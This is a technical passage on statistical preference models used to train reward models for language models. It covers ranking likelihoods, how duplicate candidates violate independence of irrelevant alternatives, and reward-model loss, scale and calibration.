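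The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, A's win over C follows and adds no information. In the table, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine candidates carry only about as much information as 11 independent comparisons, so a program that treats all 36 as independent would report standard errors little more than half their true size.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge to the true scores as the number of rankings grows, and that the full likelihood has the smaller asymptotic variance, so its estimates are more precise when the data set is large. Their proof assumes that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the score is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and response.

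For limited data, Zhu and colleagues' error bound is worse for the full likelihood than for splitting rankings into pairs, because only the full likelihood's bound grows with K. They think this is because their proof is loose, not because the method is worse, and their simulation supports them. They generated features and true weights at random in three dimensions and simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items. Both methods' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine items than with four.

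When the candidates are equally strong, splitting increases the variance of the scores by about 4 percent for rankings of three, 6 percent for four and 14 percent for nine, approaching 33 percent as K grows. In the running example, splitting increases the variance of the estimated gap between B and C by 9 percent, but that of the gap between A and B by only 0.5 percent. The gap between A and B matters more for choosing the best answer, so a developer who selects the top candidate would gain almost nothing from the full likelihood here.

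Splitting also has an advantage when the ranking model is wrong. If raters follow the mirrored Gumbel model, their pairwise win rates still match the Bradley-Terry formula, so with enough rankings, splitting recovers the scores 2, 1 and 0. The full likelihood gives 1.89, 0.90 and 0, because it also has to fit how often each candidate comes first among three. The order is right and the error is small, but more data would not remove it.

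Published comparisons of the two methods reach different conclusions. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) summarises work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who showed that longer rankings can improve efficiency if the candidates in each set are chosen well. But they found that splitting ran faster and gave better results in practice. The paper also cites Xu and Kankanhalli, who studied almost certain preferences, where a small change in one can greatly alter the predictions for others. Both models have this weakness, but it is less severe in Plackett-Luce.

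### Whether people rank as the model assumes

The value of a ranking depends on the noise in the rater's impressions being independent. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show that under the Plackett-Luce model, which makes this assumption, the results for pairs with no candidate in common are independent, even within one ranking. A researcher could therefore ask someone to rank four copies of A and four copies of B together, match each copy of A with a copy of B, and get four independent comparisons from a single request. In theory, this reduces the number of requests roughly in proportion to K.

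Wang and colleagues warn that this saving may be an artefact of the model, because no real person would judge the copies independently. In the running example, the model predicts that A wins all four pairs only 29 percent of the time. A person would notice that the copies are identical and probably give the same verdict four times, so the model would treat one opinion as four independent ones.

The warning is about their own method of saving requests and does not contradict the proof by Zhu and colleagues. But ordinary rankings can have a similar problem, the clustering by rater described earlier, because a rater's preference for short answers affects every position in the list.

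People also struggle to rank long lists, so Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small K and cite Saaty and Ozdemir's recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options. Sorting seven answers by comparing them two at a time takes about 13 decisions, even for a rater who never makes a mistake. By the calculation above, the finished ranking is worth about nine independent comparisons. The rater saves time by reading each answer in full only once, but still has to make all those decisions.

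Katkuri and colleagues suggest that researchers usually ask people about pairs partly because similar options are hard to rank. A judge model can rank several candidates in one call and does not get tired. But it may still have trouble telling similar candidates apart, and a longer list gives it more of them to consider at once.

### Experiments that train on lists

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) tested training language models on lists of responses. It built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model, on a logarithmic scale, and then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores. Tang and Feng replaced that formula with the K-way rule for a single pick, or with its Plackett-Luce extension for a ranking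 of the top two.

The experiment also included the Mallows-RMJ model, which uses only the order of the candidates. For a pair, the better response wins with a fixed probability, regardless of the score gap. A reward model, rather than people, supplied all the preferences.

The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical prompts and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

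| Training data | Choice model | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Pairs | Bradley-Terry (DPO) | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| One pick | K-way rule | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Top two | Plackett-Luce | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Pairs | Mallows-RMJ | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| One pick | Mallows-RMJ | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
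| Top two | Mallows-RMJ | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

Replacing pairs with a single pick under the K-way rule raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by nearly 8 points but the length-corrected rate by only 0.1 points, so much of the apparent gain may have come from longer answers, as with the General Preference Model. The 3-point gain on Arena-Hard is not corrected for length, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap slightly. Ranking the top two instead of picking one made almost no difference on Arena-Hard and slightly lowered both AlpacaEval win rates.

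The Mallows-RMJ rows suggest that the choice model mattered at least as much as the lists. With pairs alone, Mallows-RMJ had a higher raw win rate than either list method based on the K-way rule. Adding the top two raised its results on all three measures. For a second model, Gemma-2-9B-it, Tang and Feng report only the top-two version, which beat DPO by 3.7 points on raw AlpacaEval and 1.0 on Arena-Hard but trailed it by 2.4 points after the length correction.

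Katkuri and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting a ranking more directly, although in robotics. A simulated robot arm tried to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked sets of three to five images by how close the task was to completion. The researchers trained one reward model on the full Plackett-Luce likelihood and another on pairs split from rankings collected in the same way, then used each to train the robot. A third version used only single pairs, collected with the same number of requests to GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure is the average final success rate over five training runs.

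| Images ranked | Fitting method | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | Full likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | Split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | Split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Full likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5 | Split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Splitting had the higher average in six of the nine matched comparisons. The largest difference favored the other method, on the button-pressing task with training on rankings of five. Its p-value was 0.045 before correcting for the nine comparisons and 0.405 after, so the experiment found no reliable difference between the methods.

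Rankings also did not clearly beat single pairs, although a ranking of five implies ten comparisons and a pair only one. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive on each task, but the best size differed between tasks, and a developer would not know in advance which to use.

Five runs are too few to detect the full likelihood's theoretical advantage over splitting. For rankings of three to five equally strong candidates, splitting should increase the variance of the scores by only 4 to 9 percent. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per training round instead of four, the full likelihood averaged 49 percent success and splitting averaged 55 percent. Individual runs ranged from 0 to 85 percent with the full likelihood and from 0 to 100 percent with splitting.

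## Near-duplicate candidates and the K-way rule

Suppose the language model in the running example produces a fourth answer that restates B in different words. Raters like the paraphrase exactly as much as B, so it also has a score of 1 and a strength of 2.72. The total strength rises from 11.11 to 13.83, so A's share under the K-way rule falls from 66.5 to 53.4 percent. B and its paraphrase together get 39.3 percent, up from 24.5 percent for B alone before the paraphrase was added.

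This prediction is implausible because the paraphrase gives raters nothing new to choose. Someone who prefers A's explanation to B's has no reason to switch after reading B's twice. A should keep its 66.5 percent, and the two versions of B should split 24.5 percent. Further copies make the error worse, and with three versions of B, the rule gives them a higher combined probability than A.

| Versions of B | A | B's idea, all versions | C |
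|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 44.7% | 49.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 33.6% | 61.8% | 4.5% |

### Why text violates IIA

The error comes from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a consequence of Luce's axiom that keeps the ratio between two candidates' shares fixed when other candidates are added. If raters split B's 24.5 percent evenly between two versions, each version gets 12.2 percent, and the ratio of A to B grows from 2.7 to 5.4. IIA rules out this change, so the K-way rule must take the paraphrase's share from every candidate in proportion, including A.

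The noise model also explains this mistake. The K-way rule assumes that a rater's impressions of the candidates vary independently, so two versions of B get two chances to make a strong impression. Together they are as likely to be chosen as a single answer with a score of 1.69, which is B's score plus the logarithm of 2. But a rater who finds one version dull will probably find the other dull too, so the second version should add almost nothing to the chance that either is chosen.

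Economists know the problem as the red bus/blue bus paradox. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Bierlaire's course slides, *Nested logit*, use a version in which travellers choose between a car and a bus that take equally long. Each should get half the travellers. If some buses are red and others blue, and we enter the two colours as separate options, the K-way rule gives each option a third, so the predicted share of car drivers falls from a half to a third even though the buses differ only in colour.

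Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, apply the argument to language models. (This is not the Xu group that counted cycles in judge models.) In their example, people choose a favourite pet, and adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". They argue that human preferences for text violate IIA in general, because almost any message has others that mean practically the same. IIA can still hold between answers that express different ideas. In the running example, the paraphrase need not change the ratio of A to C.

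### How often samples repeat

Candidates are usually many samples from one language model, so near-copies are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 language models. It measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The 25 models' 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

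Answers to the same request share a subject, so some of this similarity would appear even among answers that raters find quite different. A count of distinct answers is closer to what the K-way rule requires, and *The Alignment Tax* (2026) provides one. It took ten samples for each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared many word pairs. Samples from the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had no training on instructions or preferences, formed 9.26 groups on average. Samples from the instruction-tuned version formed 3.58, and for 28.5 percent of questions all ten fell into one group.

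*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu with single-group rates of 40 to 79 percent on TruthfulQA. Liu traced the loss of variety to preference training and found that the earlier stage of imitating good answers preserved variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted answers as different only when the difference mattered for the task. By that measure, variety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not collapse during preference training and sometimes increased. The paper also treats sameness as desirable when a task has a well-specified objective. The number of near-duplicates therefore depends on the model, the prompt and what counts as a copy, but ten sampled answers may contain fewer than ten separate ideas.

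### What duplicates do to fitted scores

Duplicates also cause errors when developers fit scores to raters' picks. In an example from Xu and colleagues, raters see three answers and pick one. Two of the answers are equivalent, and 60 percent of raters like them. The other 40 percent like the third.

1. The majority has no preference between its two answers, so each gets half of 60 percent. The shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.
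2. The K-way rule reproduces these shares only if the minority's answer has 4/3 of the strength of each majority answer.
3. The minority's answer therefore gets the higher score, by ln(4/3), or 0.29.

With these scores, the model predicts that the minority's answer would beat either of the others 57 percent of the time, but the true rate is 40 percent.

This error is the opposite of the one in the running example, where the scores were right but the rule gave the repeated idea too large a share. Here the shares are right, but the rule gives the repeated idea too low a score because it treats a split vote as a lack of support for each answer.

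Xu and colleagues then let the reference model generate the sets at random. Let q be the chance that it produces an answer of the majority's type, and K the number of answers in a set. They prove that training fails for K of 3 or more if the proportion of raters in the majority is below

F(q) = (q - q^K) / (1 - q^K - (1 - q)^K)

F(q) is the average proportion of majority-type answers in the sets that contain both types. Sets with only one type provide no information about which type raters prefer. If raters choose a majority-type answer in a smaller proportion of the mixed sets than F(q), the majority type's fitted score is lower than the other type's.

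For a reference model that produces the majority's preferred type 80 percent of the time, the threshold is 0.50 at K = 2, 0.60 at K = 3 and 0.66 at K = 4, and it approaches 0.80 as K grows. If 60 percent of raters prefer that type, it scores higher than the other type at K = 2, ties at K = 3 and scores lower at K = 4. Failure is more likely when the reference model produces the popular type more often, because the sets then contain more answers of that type, which split the majority's vote.

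As the number of picks grows, the trained language model's chance of producing the majority's type approaches zero in both standard RLHF and DPO. Xu and colleagues also simulated the 60 percent majority with this reference model, averaging over 100 runs. With large amounts of data, language models trained on pairs consistently gave the majority's type of answer, while those trained on larger candidate sets consistently gave the minority's.

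The proof assumes that raters are completely indifferent between answers of the same type and that the reward model gives those answers the same score. Real raters will have some preference between two paraphrases, which should weaken the effect. Still, the situation is common. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer service agent and later trains on the one the agent picks.

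### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested the failure on real text, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered with a short "no", while GPT-4 added some information about him. To simulate raters, they asked GPT-4 to pick its favourite answer, and told it to prefer a concise answer in 30 percent of cases and an informative one otherwise. The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, whether they saw two answers or four.

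The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. They trained another on 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Both models started from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers then tested how well each model predicted the raters' choices on 1,000 new pairs.

The model trained on pairs was right about 70 percent of the time, the same accuracy as always favouring GPT-4. The model trained on sets of four was right less than 50 percent of the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The theory predicts this reversal because GPT-4's three answers split 70 percent of the picks, about 23 percent each, while GPT-3.5's single answer gets 30 percent.

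The experiment shows that a neural reward model can make the mistake, but not how often it happens in practice. It used only one prompt, although Xu and colleagues say that others gave similar results. The raters were simulated, and their two instructions created the division that the theory requires. The result also depended on the three-to-one mix. With two answers from each source, GPT-4's would have received 35 percent of the picks each and GPT-3.5's 15 percent, so the scores would have been in the right order.

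Tang and Feng saw no such collapse. On one benchmark, their training on single picks did somewhat better than training on pairs. A single reward model made all their picks, so there was no group of raters whose votes could split.

### Collecting pairs or full rankings

Comparing answers in pairs prevents the split vote, because raters never choose between both of the majority's answers and the minority's at once. For data already collected as picks from larger sets, Xu and colleagues suggest converting each pick into several pairwise choices, which they say might be more robust. Their example shows that any gain in robustness depends on what raters recorded. The table gives the majority's lead in score for the three answers above, assuming that raters order equivalent answers at random.

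| What raters record | Fitting method | Majority's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between pairs | Bradley-Terry | 0.41 |
| One pick from three | K-way rule | -0.29 |
| One pick from three | Split into pairs | -0.29 |
| Full ranking of three | Split into pairs | 0.41 |
| Full ranking of three | Plackett-Luce | 0.69 |

Splitting single picks into pairwise comparisons does not change the result. A rater who picks one of the majority's answers adds one win over the minority's answer, but a rater who picks the minority's answer adds two wins, one over each of the others. The minority's answer therefore gets 0.8 wins per rater, while the majority's answers together get 0.6 against it. In a full ranking, the majority's raters also place their second answer above the minority's, so each adds two wins instead of one. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT before splitting them into pairs, so its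 method avoids this particular failure.

Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the variety of people's preferences, scores an answer by the logarithm of the language model's probability for it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60 percent of raters prefer an idea with 10 wordings and 40 percent prefer an idea with 100. The method makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. Because the other idea has ten times as many wordings, the language model produces the popular one only 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since a thousand-word idea can be worded in far more ways than a ten-word one.

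### Duplicates in pairwise data

If one set of scores describes every pair, as in the running example, adding a paraphrase leaves the other scores unchanged. When raters disagree, copies can change the scores even in pairwise data, because the fit ranks candidates by their average win rates. In the earlier colour example, red had the highest score although 60 percent of raters preferred blue to red. With four copies of blue, red's average win rate falls from 70 to 52 percent and each blue's falls from 60 to 54 percent, so blue ranks above red. A maximal lottery, the method that Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested, would return blue in both cases.

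Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to such copies. They call a method robust if adding a close enough copy of an existing answer changes every score by as little as we like. In their case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies.

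Their remedy weights each answer by how unusual it is. An answer's weight is the proportion of all possible answers that lie closer to that answer than to any other in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. An answer and its copy share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. In the Paris study, the weighted fit gave about the same average scores with and without the copies.

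Procaccia and colleagues note that the study shows only one case, so it does not establish how common the problem is. Answers to a plain request to describe Paris might be more balanced than the ones in the study. The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but in practice raters often see each answer only once. As a possible solution, they suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one alternative.

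### Merging copies before weighting

A system that draws its output by K-way shares can likewise group candidates with the same meaning, keep one from each group and calculate the shares for those. In the running example, this restores the shares of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. Dividing each candidate's strength by the number of copies in its group has the same effect when the copies have equal scores.

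It is hard to decide what counts as a copy. Two explanations of why the sky is blue may differ only in the word "not", so a measure based on shared words would merge a correct answer with a wrong one. Keeping the highest-scoring member of each group makes such a merge less harmful if the reward model scores the correct answer higher. A strict similarity threshold avoids false merges but leaves paraphrases with separate shares.

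Merging also discards how many times an idea appeared, which can be useful evidence. On problems with one correct answer, independent attempts often agree because they are correct, so returning the most common answer is a reasonable method by itself. Merging makes most sense for open-ended prompts, where the number of copies reflects what the language model tends to produce more than the quality of an idea.

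### Choice models without IIA

Another approach is to replace the K-way rule with a model that accounts for similarity between candidates. *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026), which reviews models for delivery services, describes the nested logit model. It groups similar options into nests and lets the noise be correlated within each nest. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how distinct the members of a nest are.

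1. The strength of a nest is the sum of exp(r/λ) over its members, raised to the power λ.
2. The rater picks a nest with probability proportional to its strength.
3. Within the nest, the rater picks a member with probability proportional to exp(r/λ).

When λ is 1, this model is the K-way rule, and when λ is near 0, only the best member of a nest counts. If B and its paraphrase share a nest with λ at 0.5, A gets 60.4 percent, B and its paraphrase together get 31.4 percent, and C gets 8.2 percent. Removing the paraphrase then gives B more than half of the paraphrase's share, compared with only a quarter under the K-way rule. But someone still has to decide which answers belong together, which is also the main difficulty with merging.

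The mixed logit model instead lets the same answer have different scores for different raters and averages the K-way rule over them. If one group of raters strongly prefers the majority's type of answer and another strongly prefers the minority's, the model can reproduce the shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and still predict that the majority's answer wins 60 percent of pairs. *MixDPO* (2026), which brings the model into preference training, cites a proof by McFadden and Train that mixed logit can approximate any model in which raters pick the option with the strongest impression. This flexibility means that a program has to estimate the choice probabilities by simulation, and richer distributions of preferences are harder to identify from data. The K-way rule also still applies within each group, so an idea with two copies still counts twice for raters who waver between ideas.

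Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied a third option, the correlated probit model, in which the impressions of all candidates follow a joint normal distribution. Fitting the model can show which candidates appeal to the same raters, but they prove that no number of pairwise comparisons is enough to do this. If all candidates are equally good on average, raters split evenly on every pair, whether the impressions are unrelated or almost identical. Picks from sets of three are enough to recover the correlations, although the number required grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

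When raters compare two answers at a time, split votes don't distort the scores, but the comparisons can't show how raters would divide their picks among similar answers shown together. Picks from three or more answers can show this, but they distort the scores from any model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

On simulated data with strong correlations and equal average quality, the probit model trained on choices among three items predicted 79 percent of choices correctly, compared with 50 percent for the K-way rule. The gain almost disappeared on real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ran 16 tests on ratings of jokes, films and sushi, and the two models had the same median accuracy in 14 of them. The probit model was 2 points better in one of the other tests and 1 point worse in the last. These items were mostly distinct, so the tests are weak evidence about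 sets full of paraphrases, where correlation should matter more.

The correlations can still affect which items to offer together. For a two-item sushi menu, the K-way model gave fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The correlated model gave tuna and sea urchin, and more people found a favourite on that menu. The same reasoning applies to a system that shows a user two candidate answers instead of one.

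*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), which trains a reward model for best-of-n selection, treats IIA as a tolerable approximation when all the candidates answer one prompt, but adds that correlated alternatives would need a richer model of the noise. Samples for one prompt are often near-copies, so this exception may apply to much of ordinary use.

### Returning the top score

Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring candidate rather than assigning shares, so it returns A whether the set contains one version of B or five. If A has a copy with the same score, the system can return either one.

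This protection fails if the reward model learned from single picks among near-copies, because its scores already contain the error. With the three answers from Xu and colleagues, best-of-n would always return the minority's answer. Drawing from the same three by K-way shares would return one of the majority's answers 60 percent of the time, because the errors in the scores and in the shares cancel. They cancel only if the selection sets contain the same mix of copies as the training sets.

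Duplicate candidates also reduce what best-of-n gains from extra samples. A system that generates ten answers may have only three or four distinct ones to choose from.

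## Reward models that score outputs never compared

The methods so far require comparisons of the candidates, so they cannot score newly written responses. A reward model is trained on past comparisons of other responses to predict each score from the text of the prompt and the response.

In typical training data for reward models, each response appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models were compared 1.7 million times, which is more than 26,000 comparisons for each model. With only one comparison per response, fitting a separate score to each response would be useless, because every winner's score would end up infinitely far above its loser's and no comparison would link one pair to another.

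Sports analysts have the same problem with a team that has not played yet, so they predict its strength from features such as its roster. In 1973 Springall gave the Bradley-Terry model this form by making each score a weighted sum of features. Suppose one feature records whether an answer about the sky mentions the scattering of light. Every comparison between an answer that mentions it and one that does not helps to estimate the feature's weight, which the model can then use to score answers that no rater has seen.

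### The network and its loss

A reward model uses a language model instead of hand-picked features. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, the language model takes the prompt and response together as input. A small added layer turns its internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, the score.

For each comparison in the training data, the network scores the winner and the loser separately. If g is the winner's score minus the loser's, the loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted chance of the verdict:

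loss = -ln P(winner beats loser) = ln(1 + exp(-g))

This loss is the negative of the log-likelihood used for a fixed set of candidates, so training minimizes it. Its derivative with respect to the gap g is -(1 - P), where P is the predicted probability of the verdict. Each training step therefore widens the gap in proportion to the predicted probability of the opposite verdict.

| Gap in the winner's favour | Predicted chance of the verdict | Loss | Strength of the push |
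|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The push changes the network's weights, not the two scores directly:

change in weights ∝ (1 - P) × (gradient of the winner's score - gradient of the loser's score)

The reward model scores every response with the same weights, so training on a comparison of one pair also changes the scores of similar responses outside that pair. Anything that changes both scores in a pair equally cancels out, so the model learns only from the differences between the two texts.

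To use this loss for InstructGPT, OpenAI split rankings of four to nine responses into pairs. According to Lambert, the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were unrelated. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over the data would train the model on it eight times. OpenAI instead processed all the pairs for a prompt together and averaged their losses.

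### How much data the theory requires

Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with this loss can recover the true scores. They assume that a fixed embedding represents each prompt and response, that the true score varies smoothly with the embedding, and that raters rarely compare responses of very different quality. If training comes close to the best fit the network allows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, and the differences between scores then approach their true values.

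The proof shows that the method is sound in principle, but its bound is too loose to guide data collection. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks with the number of comparisons N as

N^(-(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, β measures how smooth the true score is, and α measures how rare lopsided pairs are. With β = 2, α = 1 and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the exponent is about -0.002. Doubling the data would then reduce the bound by little more than a tenth of one percent. Real reward models presumably learn faster because the relevant differences between texts are simpler than the theory allows for.

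The proof also shows that lopsided pairs magnify errors. A small error in a predicted probability p is multiplied by 1 / (p(1 - p)) in the score gap, a factor of about 5 at a win rate of 73 percent and about 100 at 99 percent. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses fairly close in quality.

Close pairs have the opposite drawback, since raters often order them wrongly. In an example from the same paper, the true scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and a rater's chance of choosing the better one follows the logistic curve. Raters choose correctly in 67.5 percent of random pairs when the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and in 77.8 percent when it is 2.

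### Whether only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used for selection only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, and does not have to predict probabilities. The argument holds for best-of-n but not for K-way shares, which depend on the gaps between scores. It also fails for training that maximises the average score, because stretching the scale unevenly can change which mixture of responses has the highest average.

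They also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy raters must agree with the true order, but the conditions are demanding. With the theorem's two error parameters both at 0.05, a model has to match 99.75 percent of the raters' verdicts, and the theorem then guarantees the right order for at most 75 percent of pairs. The theorem does not apply when raters choose the better response less than 85 percent of the time, because no model could match their verdicts often enough.

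If only the order matters, a simpler method may be enough. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, one response labelled "won" and the other "lost". They trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response and used its log-odds as the score. In the running example, if all pairs meet equally often, A wins 81 percent of its comparisons, B 50 percent and C 19 percent. The classifier's scores would be 1.42, 0 and -1.42. The gaps are wider than the Bradley-Terry gaps of 1, but the order is the same.

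They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs. The responses came from three small language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each before and after fine-tuning. The prompts came from two Anthropic data sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model replaced the raters, with errors added to its judgments. Each newly trained reward model then chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the golden model was used to measure the improvement.

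The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong verdicts rose from 5 to 38 percent, though the Bradley-Terry models did better when that share was below 10 percent. All the reward models were small networks or decision trees that took fixed embeddings as input, so the results may not carry over to reward models in which training changes the whole language model.

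### A free constant for each prompt

As with scores for a fixed set of candidates, a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common zero if raters compare only answers to the same prompt. If a system used these scores to find the prompts with the weakest answers, perhaps to draw more samples for them, it could therefore be comparing arbitrary constants.

One remedy is to penalize the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair's average score towards zero without changing the gap between them. This makes the constants predictable, but only by treating the typical answer to every prompt as equally good.

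Comparisons across prompts would supply the missing information. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, training on such comparisons led to better selection than training on comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more and so are misranked less often. Two responses drawn at random for one prompt had an average score gap close to that of pairs deliberately chosen to be similar, which suggests that ordinary preference data contain many near-ties. However, the golden model used in these experiments can score any response, while a person asked whether an explanation of tides is better than a letter of condolence has no clear standard to apply.

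### Why the scale keeps growing

The loss on a verdict falls whenever the score gap grows in the winner's favour, and it never reaches zero. Conflicting verdicts normally limit this growth. If raters split 73 to 27 on a pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. But when each pair has only one verdict, no pair has conflicting verdicts, and a large network may be able to fit them all. It can then keep lowering the loss by multiplying every score by the same factor greater than 1.

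A gap grows more slowly as the push weakens. If each step widened a gap by an amount equal to the push, the gap would take about 8 steps to grow from 0 to 2, about 150 to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. The scale of the final scores therefore depends partly on how long training lasts.

Suppose the score gap between A and B reaches 5, although raters would prefer A only 73 percent of the time. The model predicts a 99.3 percent win rate for A. Its average loss on new verdicts is 1.35, compared with 0.58 at the correct gap and 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score. It still scores A higher, so an accuracy test would not reveal this overconfidence.

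Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a second pass could help. Of their best models for 18 combinations of starting model and data, eight had gone through the data twice. They measured accuracy, which doesn't fall when all the gaps between scores grow together, so the second pass may still have made the predicted probabilities worse.

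Verdicts from judge models make inflated gaps more likely, because they often do not reflect how raters would split. More verdicts from the same judge would not necessarily correct the gaps. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that the judge was not trained to match the split among raters.

### Margins and penalties

Some developers change the loss to use information about how strongly raters preferred the winner. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap:

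loss = -ln P, with P = 1 / (1 + exp(-(g - m)))

If a rater gave one response 5 out of 5 and the other 2, for example, m could be 3. The reward model then has to score the winner three points above the loser before the loss falls to the level that the ordinary version gives for equal scores.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares this with a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by m instead. The table gives the losses when m is 3 for a strong preference and 1 for a slight one, so the scaled loss for a slight preference equals the ordinary loss.

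| Gap in the winner's favour | Ordinary | Margin, slight preference | Margin, strong preference | Scaled, strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| -1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| -3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With a margin, the loss can be high even when the model ranks the outputs correctly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that this may push the model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss has the same effect as counting each strong preference three times, so slight preferences, which are more often mistaken, have less influence.

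Margins also make the scale harder to interpret. Suppose raters split 73 to 27 between A and B, and every verdict has a margin of 1. The fitted gap rises from 1 to about 1.65, so the ordinary formula would predict that A wins 84 percent of the time. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements shrank at larger scale, and no variant of the loss has become standard.

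A penalty on large gaps stops the scores from growing without limit. If we add 0.05 times the square of the gap to the loss, a unanimous pair settles at a gap of 1.63 and a predicted win rate of 84 percent. With 0.01 times the square, it settles at 2.82 and 94 percent. For pairs with a single verdict, the developer's choice of penalty therefore largely determines the predicted win rate.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

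A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Responses that it gives an 80 percent chance of winning a comparison should win 80 percent of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines the expected calibration error for preferences as the average distance between predicted and actual win rates, which researchers estimate by grouping comparisons with similar predictions. If responses with a predicted chance of about 90 percent win only 75 percent of the time, that group's error is about 15 percentage points.

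Errors can cancel in the average. Suppose a model predicts 80 percent for every pair, but the true rate is 95 percent for pairs of proofs and 65 percent for pairs of poems. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the measured error is zero even though every prediction is off by 15 points.

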